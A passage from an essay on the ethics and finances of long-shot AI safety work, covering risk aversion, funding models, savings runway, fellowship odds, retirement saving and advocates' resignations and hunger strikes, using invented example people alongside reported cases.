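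A critic might answer that an altruist shouldn't care who achieves the result. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, distinguish wanting the world to be better from wanting to be the one who makes it better. They imagine Jacinta and Abdullah passing a pond where a child is drowning, with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would make the better rescuer, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to do good herself. Her choice is worse for the child, so they conclude that it isn't purely benevolent.

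They find the same fault in people who avoid gambles because they want to be sure of making a difference. Suppose 200 donors can each save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 20. If they all play safe, they save 200 people. If they all gamble and their results are independent, they save 400 on average, and the chance that they save more than 200 is over 99%. By playing safe, each donor avoids a risk that the group hardly faced, and about 200 more people die than if they had all gambled. *Better difference-making views*, a reply, proposes modified versions of the view that are meant to avoid such problems, for instance by not always comparing what a person does with what would happen if they did nothing.

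Greaves and colleagues claim only that this kind of caution isn't benevolence, not that wanting to make a difference is immoral, which leaves room for Long's point. The engineer can care about having something to show for a career, much as they care about friendships or a decent salary, and Scheffler's personal prerogative would let them give that wish extra weight. The wish then counts as part of what the engineer would give up, but it doesn't make the project less valuable to the people it might save.

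### Whether caution about lives is reasonable

A person can also be cautious about the results themselves, whoever brings them about. EA Forum's *Risk aversion* calls this pure risk aversion, which means preferring the safe option even when a gamble would give more, on average, of what the person values. The falling value of each extra dollar doesn't explain this preference, because it applies even when every extra life saved counts the same.

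Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, defends risk aversion with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise will see none. The second reserve has a higher average, 50, but it seems perfectly rational for her to choose the first.

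Pettigrew uses a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good ones less. In a simple version, a gamble that pays off with probability p and otherwise yields nothing is worth

pᵏ × the value of success

A person with a k of 1 is risk-neutral. With a k of 1.5, which Pettigrew calls moderate, a 50% chance of 100 birds is worth about as much as 35 birds for certain. The same person would treat a 1% chance as if it were 0.1%, so a 1% chance of saving 200 people would be worth a fifth of a life instead of two lives.

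The people in danger might object to this caution. Suppose 1,000 people are about to die, and a rescuer can either save two of them at random or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person has a 0.2% chance of surviving under the first option and a 1% chance under the second. All 1,000 would want the gamble, however cautious they are, because all that is at stake for each of them is whether they live. But a rescuer with k at 1.5 would save the two. Pettigrew considers a similar objection and correctly replies that any plausible way of choosing that judges outcomes by total wellbeing will sometimes override everyone's preferences, though that would be uncomfortable to tell the people in danger.

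This kind of caution may not count against AI safety work at all. The rule applies to how the world turns out, and most people who worry about AI think humanity will probably survive. Suppose survival is 90% likely and extinction is the only alternative. With k at 1.5, a small increase in the chance of survival counts about 1.4 times as much as it would for a risk-neutral person. It counts for more whenever survival is more than 44% likely, and for less below that. So if an engineer who thinks the risk is 10% turns down a long shot out of caution, that caution is about their own record rather than humanity's future.

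Pettigrew reaches the opposite result by adding an outcome worse than extinction, a long future in which almost everyone suffers. In his model, this miserable future has a 1 in 10 million chance, and a long happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance. With k at 1.5, the miserable future gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one, despite being 100 times less likely. His rule then favours a charity that brings humanity to a painless end over one that prevents extinction. He says many people will take this to refute one of the assumptions, but he takes no position himself.

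His other main example seems more useful to someone choosing a project. A climber is leading seven others up a mountain on one rope, and if she falls on the next stretch, they will all fall with her. She can't consult them, but she knows that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the cautious among them should get extra weight. He doesn't extend this to choices where the worst result is only disappointing. Likewise, the graduate needs nobody's permission to risk a wasted year. But a project with a 0.2% chance of helping a dangerous system reach the public also puts other people at risk, and many of them would refuse that risk.

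### Whether a failed attempt counts

Suppose the engineer takes the unpaid year and finds nothing. They have given up $200,000 and nobody is safer. It isn't obvious whether they have done their part.

In *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, Barry and Lawford-Smith argue that a failed effort counts toward a person's duty to help others if the person meant to help and reasonably believed the effort would. They give the example of a donation to a malaria charity that is lost when the charity's servers crash. They also argue that neither sacrifice nor success alone determines whether someone has met the duty. Someone who gives 15% of their income to rescue a person whom others were already going to rescue, and who should have known this, has wasted the money and not met the duty. A woman with a rare antibody in her blood could save hundreds of people by donating, with almost no sacrifice, but having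 saved so many would hardly justify refusing to donate again.

Read literally, this condition excludes long shots, because someone with a 1% chance of success should believe that they won't help. But the malaria donor predicted wrongly and still deserves credit, because they chose well on the evidence they had. A person can do that with a long shot too. A better condition is a reasonable belief that the attempt is worth the sacrifice, given the odds.

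That condition still matters. Barry and Lawford-Smith expect people to respond to evidence that is easy to find, so an engineer who spends a year on a method that has already failed in five groups' published work may get no credit for it. They also call "intriguing", but don't defend, the proposal that inefficient efforts count for less and the person still owes the rest. Instead of doing their first year of research, the engineer could have paid for more than twice as much work by someone more experienced. If the engineer owes a tenth of their pay, a failed year might therefore count, on that proposal, as less than the ten years of giving that $200,000 would cover.

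They don't think the effort has to be unpleasant. A doctor who loves volunteering in disaster zones has done as much towards meeting her duty as one who hates it. They also think a given sum usually counts for more when it comes from a poorer person, so losing $6,000 on a failed project would count for more if the graduate lost it than if the engineer did.

They still give luck a role, because they think a lucky success can satisfy the duty even when the person had no good reason to expect it, provided that the person meant to help. On this view, if two engineers pursue equally careless projects and only one project happens to work, the engineer who succeeded has done enough and the other still owes something.

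Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams discussed this kind of luck in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel noted that a drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement faces much less blame than one who drives just as badly and kills a pedestrian. He thought we can't easily give up these judgments, even though we also believe that people shouldn't be blamed for what they can't control. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to live and work in Tahiti. On Williams's view, only success as a painter could justify the choice, and the painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed. Even if he succeeds, his family could reasonably resent the choice.

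Williams's case is a warning to anyone whose attempt depends on other people's sacrifices. If the parent spent the $14,000 on a research project and it failed, their child would go without, and "it had a 1% chance" would be a poor explanation. It would be poor even if the project worked, because the parent would have gambled with the child's security. When only the person trying makes sacrifices, luck seems a bad basis for praise or blame. The roughly 198 people who fail take the same risk as the two who succeed, and without them the group would have little chance of success.

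### Failures that go unreported

People can judge a project's odds of success only if they hear about projects that failed. Hall and Woodward's figures are useful because they include founders who ended up with nothing. AI safety has no comparable record, and people whose projects succeeded have more reason to write about them.

Suppose two of the 200 attempts succeed and both researchers publish, while only one in 20 of the others writes up what went wrong. A newcomer would find two successes and about ten failures, and might conclude that such projects work 17% of the time. 80,000 Hours mentions working with lots of people who applied for jobs that seemed out of reach, got them and did well. It gives no figure for those who applied and were rejected, so readers can learn little about the odds from this encouraging account.

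People are also bad at judging their own chances. The same article reports that more than 75% of college basketball players in the top US division expected to play professionally, but only 2% did. If AI safety researchers overrated their chances by the same factor, a supposed 1% chance would be about 1 in 3,750, and 200 independent attempts would have only a 5% chance of producing at least one success.

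Not publishing failures also wastes money. Take the idea that has a 10% chance of being right and, if it is right, gives each attempt a 10% chance of success. After 22 failures, the chance that the idea is right has fallen to about 1%, and the next person's chance of success has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. Unless the 22 people publish their results so that others can try something else, another 178 people may spend $30,000 each, or $5.3 million in total, on an idea that is almost certainly wrong.

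### Individuals or a fund

At $30,000 each, 200 attempts cost $6 million. If people pay for their own attempts, the engineer spends a thirtieth of their savings, but the parent and the graduate can't take part, since they have $14,000 and $6,000. Wealth would then determine who takes part, instead of ability. The attempts might also be less varied, because people from similar backgrounds may be more likely to share a mistaken idea.

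Those who succeed can usually expect a job or more funding afterwards, while those who fail have an awkward gap to explain to employers. A fund can bear these losses much more easily. For the same $6 million, it gets an 87% chance of at least one success, whereas a person who pays for their own attempt gets a 1% chance. Everyone who would be safer benefits from the attempts, so it seems unfair for the unlucky to bear nearly all the cost.

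Grants are the simplest way to do this, because the money arrives before the work and the recipient keeps it if the work fails. But a flat $30,000 wouldn't cover the parent's $38,000 of essential spending, so a fund that wants applicants with children has to pay according to need. Grants will also attract some people who don't try very hard, and one remedy is to pay in stages. If all 200 people got $7,500 for three months and the most promising half got the rest, the fund would spend $3.75 million. This works only if three months is long enough to tell which projects are promising, and with 1% odds it may not be. A fund could also hold back a small final payment until the recipient publishes what happened.

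Salaries protect people better than grants do, because an organisation can move a researcher to another project when one fails. They may also produce better work. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder with a high tolerance for risk, seemed to get better results than the more cautious US National Institutes of Health. The drawback is that an organisation's staff may all come to favour the same idea, and 200 attempts based on one idea are no better than a few.

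Severance pay covers the period without income after a failure. Six months of living costs would be $9,000 for the graduate living alone and $19,000 for the parent at essential spending. Adding this to a grant is expensive, but it might allow someone with no savings to apply. If an AI company pays the severance, it works less well for people who leave to criticise the company, because the company could demand silence in return.

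Retrospective prizes pay only for success, so donors never have to guess in advance which projects will work. They are a poor way to fund long shots. For a 1% chance to cover a $30,000 outlay, the prize has to be $3 million on average, and that is enough only for someone who is risk-neutral about money. If the engineer's relative risk aversion is 1, and savings are all that count, the prize must satisfy

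0.99 × ln(870,000) + 0.01 × ln(870,000 + prize) = ln(900,000)

which gives about $25 million. With two winners on average, that comes to $50 million, compared with $6 million for paying everyone in advance. If it is 2, no prize is large enough, because even unlimited wealth would add too little to the engineer's life to make up for a 99% chance of losing $30,000. Counting the engineer's future pay would lower these figures, but the graduate couldn't enter at all without borrowing.

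Prizes also pay nothing whether an attempt fails harmlessly or causes a disaster, so they give entrants no more reason to avoid the disaster than the harmless failure. They make more sense as a bonus for people who already have a salary, or as a small reward for anyone who documents a failure well.

A government could pay instead. Barry and Lawford-Smith think people can delegate their duties to the state, so taxes that pay for help count towards a taxpayer's duty even if the taxpayer doesn't know about it. A levy of two cents per American would cover the $6 million. But officials who lose their jobs after five failures are unlikely to fund 198 of them.

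### What people enriched by AI have pledged

Private donors may soon have far more money than these attempts would need. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company has also put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it adds its own shares to those that employees donate.

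UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates of about $80 billion for the fund, about $23 billion for employees' pledges and about $53 billion for the company's matching contribution. These figures don't include the founders' pledge. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported before the IPO that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme. One dollar in every 3,800 that employees have pledged would pay for all 200 attempts.

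Nobody has promised this money to people whose AI safety projects fail, and much of it may go elsewhere. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and Anthropic has raised the possibility of large gifts to ordinary charities or direct payments to particular groups. Employees' donations look more promising, since TechCrunch's interviews suggested they would probably go to organisations connected with effective altruism and AI safety research.

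Pledged money may arrive late or not at all. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press in a report carried by KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the shares could fall before then. Some donors will move their shares into funds that pay charities only when the donor recommends it, so charities could wait years for the money.

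People who became rich by building advanced AI have a stronger reason to pay for safety work than the parent does. They have much more to spare, and if the technology is as dangerous as many of them say, they profited from a risk that everyone else shares. But relying on their wealth ties safety work to the companies it is supposed to check. A successful campaign to slow AI development would probably lower the value of the shares that paid for it. A donor may still fund one, but the people running it should have other sources of money in case the donor changes their mind.

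Relying on one group of donors also means separate projects can all fail together. This happened to effective altruists when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their main funders, went to prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that they have since learned not to depend too heavily on anyone. A fall in AI shares could do the same to dozens of groups at once, however different their ideas are.

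Someone who wants to start this winter can't wait for any of this. They can apply to funders that were already giving, such as Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. If they are turned down, they will have to pay for the attempt themselves.

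## How much money to have saved before taking the risk

Anyone who pays for their own attempt needs to know how long the money will last. Dividing savings by monthly spending gives a first answer, but it can be wrong by months, because people can't always reach all their savings and leaving a job changes their bills. A more careful formula is

runway in months = accessible savings ÷ (monthly spending − income that continues without the job)

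1. Add up the money the person could reach within a few weeks. Leave out retirement accounts that charge a penalty for early withdrawal, and the value of a home or car they need.
2. Estimate monthly spending after leaving. In the US this usually includes health insurance that the employer was helping to pay for. Debt repayments count too, and so does everything that dependants need.
3. Subtract any income that will continue, such as a partner's pay or rent from a lodger.
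4. Count help from family only if they have agreed to it. A free room lowers spending, while a loan adds to savings now and to debt later.
5. Set aside a reserve for finding the next job. Only the remaining months are available for the attempt.

Suppose $300,000 of the engineer's savings is in retirement accounts, and health insurance would cost the engineer and the parent $500 a month each. The graduate is under 26 and can stay on a parent's insurance. The parent cuts spending to essentials, and everyone keeps a three-month reserve.

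| Invented person | Accessible savings | Monthly spending | Runway | Left after the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $600,000 | $8,000 | 75 months | 72 months |
| Parent | $14,000 | $3,667 | 3.8 months | 0.8 months |
| Graduate, living alone | $6,000 | $1,500 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Graduate, living with family | $6,000 | $500 | 12 months | 9 months |

The parent can spend about three and a half weeks on an attempt, and the engineer can spend six years. A little outside income extends savings the most when spending is already low. If the graduate earned $300 a month from tutoring, their savings would last five months instead of four if they lived alone, and 30 months instead of 12 if they lived with family.

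### How many months to aim for

80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* (2015) recommends enough savings to live on for 6 to 12 months for most people, and up to 24 for those who want more freedom to change careers. The money protects them if they fall ill or lose a job, and it lets them try things that nobody will pay for at first. One person moved from software engineering into academic AI research after taking a year off to read.

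The article gives the example of Stephanie, an invented software engineer who wants to start a company. She has $8,000 and spends $2,000 a month. She could save $700 a month by renting out her room and moving in with her partner, and another $300 by cutting back on restaurants, the gym and holidays. Her savings would then last eight months. She wants enough for 18 months: three in case she loses her job, twelve to test her idea and three to find work if it fails. That requires another $10,000, and she plans to save an extra $500 a month for 20 months. But she takes home $5,000 a month, so if she saved everything she doesn't spend, she could start in under four months.

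Critch's advice in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously”* was for people with enough savings to live comfortably for three years. Raemon, who passed it on, later explained that they were meant to take only one or two years off work, and to stop before worry about money made it hard to think. So Critch's main disagreement with 80,000 Hours is over how much should be left at the end. Stephanie would finish her year with six months of savings, while someone following Critch would still have at least 12.

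Charity Entrepreneurship's *What is a Reasonable Financial Safety Net for a Charity Entrepreneur* argues that people often need much less cash than this. Someone starting a charity may be able to rely on a partner's income, a friend's sofa, family, insurance, government benefits or things they could sell. They may also be able to find an entry-level job within weeks. With enough of these, a person could have 12 to 24 months of safety without any savings.

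The list is useful to the graduate, who might forget that moving home triples how long their savings last. But it helps people with well-off friends and relatives most, and the parent may have neither. Some of the safety nets can also fail at the same time. A couple who both work in software could lose their jobs in the same month, and Americans who resign usually can't claim unemployment benefit.

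The next table shows how much more each person would have to save to reach three of these targets. The parent's first two figures assume essential spending, and the third assumes usual spending, because Critch wanted people to be comfortable.

| Target | Engineer | Parent | Graduate, living alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Nothing | $8,000 | $3,000 |
| 18 months | Nothing | $52,000 | $21,000 |
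| 36 months | Nothing | $130,000 | $48,000 |

By saving $2,000 a year, the parent would reach these targets in four, 26 and 65 years. Anyone who expects fully automated AI research in 2027 would consider even four years too long.

### Saving before giving

Raemon has also suggested that, by default, newcomers to effective altruism give about 1% of their disposable income and save at least 10% of their take-home pay until they have enough saved to live on for 12 to 36 months. One of his reasons is a story, which he wasn't sure he remembered correctly, about a hedge-fund worker who gave away everything they earned. When this person wanted to start a charity project, they had to ask other people for money they could have saved themselves.

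Someone who saves 10% of their pay, gives 1% and spends 89% must work 8.9 months to save one month of living expenses. At that rate, saving 12 months of expenses takes about nine years, and saving 36 months takes about 27. Someone who spends only half their pay can save roughly a month of expenses for every month of work, so cutting spending helps far more than cutting a small donation.

A critic of Raemon's default pointed out that Americans give about 2% on average, so a movement whose members give 1% might look ungenerous. People who plan to give later may never do it. Charity Entrepreneurship prefers giving now to building a large buffer, because altruistic motivation can fade sooner than people expect. 80,000 Hours advises people without a basic cushion to cut their donations, but not to zero, because it's important to keep the habit.

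The parent and the graduate should build up emergency savings first. If the parent lost their job with no savings, they could fall behind on the rent within weeks, and a $440 donation equals about three and a half days of essential spending. This doesn't excuse the engineer, who has had enough savings for years and could give away $20,000 a year without drawing on them.

80,000 Hours also raised the idea of sharing the risk. Suppose each of four people has a one-in-four chance of losing their job this year, and would need $20,000 if they did. If each puts $5,000 into a common pot, the pot can support one of them, which is the average number who will need it. But there is a 26% chance that two or more lose their jobs and the pot runs short. The chance is higher if they all depend on the same AI safety funders.

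### Who the advice leaves out

If people need their own savings to enter AI safety, the field will select for those who can save. One critic of Critch's advice added that it selects for unusually strong motivation and the ability to study alone for a long time. It would tend to exclude people who support relatives, who become depressed when working alone on a frightening subject, or who are drawn in by an interesting research problem before they worry about extinction. None of these traits has much to do with how good someone would be at the work.

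The same critic called this "moral sacrifice", the opposite of moral hazard. In moral hazard, people take risks because others will bear the losses. Here, people who fund their own work bear the losses, while almost all the benefits go to others. Raemon replied that the advice was for some people at the margin, and that the field should also offer mentoring and training. He regarded working alone as an unfortunate necessity.

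An interviewee in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* said that effective altruism has few working-class people and loses talented ones who can't afford the risk. The interviewee also thought that people do far better work with money in the bank and health insurance. If so, a flat rule such as "have 18 months saved" measures family wealth as well as prudence. The rule is still good advice for an individual, who has to pay rent even if the rule is unfair. But it's a poor hiring filter, and funders should carry more of the risk.

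### How hard it is to get a place

People need savings partly because they may wait a long time for a paid position. Hazem claims that MATS applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of deployed researchers grows 1.25-fold. These figures come from *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS. If both rates held for three years, applications per deployed researcher would roughly triple. Kidd describes the post as a set of hot takes with less support than he would like. He also has an interest in the conclusion, since he argues for more support for people who run programmes like his.

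According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied to its summer 2026 programme and 804 reached the final stage, where mentors choose among them. MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7% of the number of applicants. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were 620 full-time technical AI safety posts in 2025. If that estimate is right, the programme had more than three applicants for each of those posts.

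It is unclear whether competition is still getting worse. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, so 5.7% is a slight improvement. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, estimates its acceptance rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*. A commenter on the post guesses that rates across such programmes have been fairly constant for two years because places have grown with interest, whereas at Kidd's growth rates they would have fallen steadily. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

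Someone who applies to five programmes with a 5% chance at each has a 23% chance of at least one offer if the decisions are independent. They won't be fully independent, because the same weaknesses count against an applicant at each programme, but chance plays a part. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes one applicant whom SPAR, a part-time research programme, rejected from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised and got in touch, and the applicant eventually got a place. The same person spent 22 hours applying to MATS. The parent would have to do this in the evenings, and 22 hours of work at their wage is worth nearly $500.

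Finishing a programme doesn't guarantee a job. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and found that organisations have too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they prefer candidates who need little supervision and rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. These are only the interviewees' impressions, but they suggest that a year of solitary reading is a bad use of savings, because nobody can vouch for the person afterwards.

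Small grants have also become harder to plan around. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants averaging about $43,000, is closing. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund that starts with about $1 million, enough for 23 grants of that size, though it hopes to raise much more. Some of the old fund's managers plan to keep making grants part-time elsewhere, according to Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The new fund warns that replies will be slow in the first months, so even successful applicants will need a way to pay rent while they wait.

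### What each extra month buys

Suppose someone working full-time on AI safety has an 8% chance each month of getting a grant, fellowship or job. The figure is invented. After n months, the chance that they still have nothing is

0.92ⁿ

which is 61% after six months, 37% after 12 and 14% after 24. Going from six months to 12 raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points, while going from 24 to 30 raises it by only five.

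This assumes that everyone has the same chance and that people learn nothing about their chances from being rejected. Suppose instead that the average is still 8%, but half of newcomers have a 15% chance each month, the other half have 1%, and nobody knows at first which group they are in.

| Months without success | Still unfunded, everyone at 8% | Still unfunded, mixed group | Chance next month, mixed group |
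|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 61% | 66% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 37% | 51% | 2.9% |
| 24 | 14% | 40% | 1.4% |

In the mixed group, someone who has had no success after a year is probably one of the people with a 1% chance. Their second year is worth much less than their first, though it uses just as much money. This is the best argument against simply saving as much as possible, because people with more savings can spend years learning what they could mostly have concluded after the first 12 months.

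### Retirement savings when AI may come soon

Elon Musk has called saving for retirement irrelevant (Fortune, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*), but he has enough money to be fine if he's wrong. Less wealthy people who expect advanced AI soon are tempted to agree and to spend their retirement savings on a year of AI safety work.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement* (2025) proposes a compromise in which people multiply their usual retirement saving by their estimated chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. An engineer who plans to retire in 2050 might use the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for AGI as a stand-in. The median expert's forecasts imply a 40% chance of AGI by then, so the engineer would save 60% of the normal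 amount. Someone who is 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive before they retire would save 10%.

The post presents this as a rough draft, and its own initial calculations suggested saving somewhat more. A simple model shows why. Suppose a person works for W years, is retired for R years, and gets the same extra wellbeing from each doubling of spending. With no interest or state pension, and a chance p that they will need the savings, the best share of income to save is

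pR ÷ (W + pR)

Someone who works for 40 years and is retired for 20 saves 33% of their income if they are certain to need the money. If the chance of needing it is 60%, they save 23%, which is 69% as much. The rule of saving in proportion to the chance would give only 60% as much, because it doesn't fully account for how bad it is to be old and poor.

The rule also treats savings as useless whenever transformative AI arrives, which is true only if everyone dies or everyone becomes rich. Suppose the 40% chance of transformative AI consists of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 15% chance that it makes everyone rich, and a 15% chance that paid work disappears and people live on what they own. Savings then matter in 75% of cases, and the best amount of savings is 82% of normal.

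*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world in which expecting transformative AI makes people save much more. It assumes that AI labour will go to households in proportion to their wealth, so each household tries to save more than the others. This competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%, depending on the forecast. Because everybody saves more, nobody's share of the AI labour grows, so an altruist has little reason to join in. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about who gets the AI labour.

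Cutting back on retirement saving is therefore easier to defend than stopping, particularly for people who plan to live on grants. A commenter on *How much should EAs save for retirement* points out that funders pay for results and are unlikely to support someone whose productivity has declined with age. The commenter suggests that saving even 3–5% of income makes a big difference if a person starts early. People whose employers match pension contributions have another reason to keep paying in. Some retirement savings can also serve as runway, since Americans can generally withdraw their Roth IRA contributions, though not the growth, at any time without tax or penalty.

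### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule needs a date, a minimum balance and a description of what would justify going on. The graduate living with family could start in January with $6,000 and stop at the end of September, or earlier if savings fall to $1,500, which would cover three months of job searching. They would continue only if they had a written offer of funding, or if a researcher who had worked with them was prepared to recommend them for a particular post. They would set these conditions before starting, because if they waited until September, they would count nearly anything as progress.

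They should also ask for an honest opinion well before the end. The internal memo *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, urges staff to say so early when someone doesn't seem a good fit. Most organisations send a form rejection instead, so the graduate will have to ask. "Would you hire me within a year, and if not, what's missing?" is harder to deflect politely than "Do you have any feedback?"

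The engineer needs a rule even more than the graduate, because the engineer could go six years before running out of money forced a decision. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* describes Alice, an invented senior engineer with six months of savings, who loses money and career momentum each month she is out of work. The paper distinguishes personal losses like hers from the effort the field wastes when too many people make the same attempt. MATS had 2,203 applicants for 126 places. If each spent only the four hours that one earlier applicant spent on the general form, the applications took more than four working years in total.

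For the parent, the sensible route is to keep the job and try AI safety work part-time. SPAR offered more than 130 remote, part-time projects in spring 2026, each lasting three months and supervised by a mentor. One earlier round accepted about 18% of applicants. Suppose part-time effort gives the parent a 3% chance each month of finding a paid position, compared with 8% for full-time effort. The parent would then have a 52% chance of success after two years part-time, compared with 39% after six months full-time, which they couldn't afford anyway. Eight hours a week for three months would still cost nearly $1,600 if the parent had to pay a babysitter $15 an hour, and evening work on top of a job and a child can be exhausting.

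Paid programmes are better still for anyone who gets in. MATS offered $5,000 a month for ten weeks in autumn 2026, about $11,500 before tax, plus housing, meals and travel. The stipend alone is nearly twice the graduate's savings. Pivotal offers up to six more months of funding for strong projects, and approved about 90% of extensions in a recent round. The graduate should apply before quitting anything, and use savings to cover gaps between paid positions.

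Most of the common mistakes come from counting on money that won't be there. People forget tax on a grant, or rely on a brother's spare room that a sister is also counting on. They start looking for work when the reserve runs out instead of when they first have to use it. Some put their runway into AI shares. One commenter on the retirement post plans to buy them as a hedge against automation, and that may make sense for money they won't need for decades. But a crash could shrink the graduate's $6,000 to $3,600, cutting 12 months of runway to seven, and also leave donors who got rich from AI with less to give.

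The engineer is more likely to make the opposite mistake and wait too long. The engineer already has enough free savings to cover 72 months of spending. Working another year "to be safe" would add about 14 months that the engineer has no plan to use.

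## Resignations, jail and hunger strikes as sacrifices for AI safety

Savings can cover the rent while someone retrains, but they can't undo harms such as a criminal record or heart damage. Since 2024 a few people have risked such harms over AI, or given up shares that might have made them rich. Four questions help in judging sacrifices this large.

1. Is it likely enough to help, given what the person would lose?
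2. Would a cheaper act do as much?
3. Does the cost fall on other people, such as children?
4. Did the person choose it freely?

A sacrifice is a waste if a less demanding act would achieve as much. It wrongs somebody, even if it succeeds, when a child suffers because of it or when friends pushed the person into it.

### Resigning before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned and that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reported that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race to get there first. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their stock. He left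 with none of it, but he still has equity in OpenAI.

Coxon gave up something real by leaving two months before Anthropic went public that November. But he gave up a future gain, not money he was living on, and his OpenAI equity suggests that he could afford to. If the graduate had held the same job with $6,000 saved, giving up the same shares would have been a bigger sacrifice. Keeping the OpenAI equity doesn't make Coxon's warning less believable, because he also criticised OpenAI, and a general scare about AI would probably lower the equity's value.

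Coxon's resignation got far more attention than earlier ones, including those of William Saunders and Mrinank Sharma. Within about a week, his post had more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions about advanced AI. Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

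The lost shares can't explain most of the attention the post received, because it already had over 115 million views when Mills published that detail two days later. NDTV argued that a warning becomes harder to dismiss each time someone gives up real money to give it. That may be true of the interviews that followed, but most of the early readers knew only that an insider had quit and said AI could kill everyone.

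He might have achieved as much with a smaller sacrifice. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly backed his main claim and kept their jobs. But they spoke after he did, and both were senior. A newcomer might not have felt able to speak out. thezvi claims in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission discourage current employees from talking about these risks.

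He could also have waited until November and given the shares away. If $600,000 of stock had vested (an invented figure), it would have paid for four years of safety research at $150,000 per researcher-year. But he would have spent two more months on work he thought dangerous, and he would have given his warning as an Anthropic shareholder. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and after November he couldn't have said that until he had sold or donated all his shares.

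### Kokotajlo and the equity he expected to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI's exit papers asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, though by his own account the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists published the terms that May, OpenAI released former staff from the promise and said it would not take away anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

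Kokotajlo risked more than Coxon relative to what he had, because he already owned the shares. He lost nothing in the end, but he deserves credit for choosing as he did when it looked as though he would lose them.

His refusal also passes the test that no smaller sacrifice would have achieved the same end. Signing would have protected the money, but he refused so that he could stay free to criticise OpenAI. He used that freedom for years afterwards, and Understanding AI mentions that Joe Rogan interviewed him in the weeks after Coxon's post. The effect on his family is harder to judge, because anyone who stakes 85% of a household's wealth needs the agreement of the other adults in it and, if there are children, enough left over to look after them.

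### Hunger strikes outside AI companies

Prolonged fasting can kill or cause lasting injuries, and no number of days is safe for everyone. After 17 days without food and three without water, Umer Khalid, a 22-year-old British prisoner, had to choose between treatment and likely death within 24 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner Ends Hunger Strike in UK*. He has a form of muscular dystrophy, which may have made him more vulnerable, but other people have conditions they don't know about. Starting to eat again is also dangerous without medical care.

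Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old father of two, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025 (Morgan, 2026). Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, followed his example a few days later outside Google DeepMind's London office. Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He was on his tenth day when Pho wrote about him on 2 December in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026).

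| Striker | Demand | Duration | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter | Anthropic should stop racing to build general AI and repair the harm already done | 30 days | None |
| Trazzi | Google DeepMind should promise to stop releasing more powerful models if its rivals did | Ended before Reichstadter's | None |
| Callender | Any one of eight conditions | Still going on day ten | No immediate comment |

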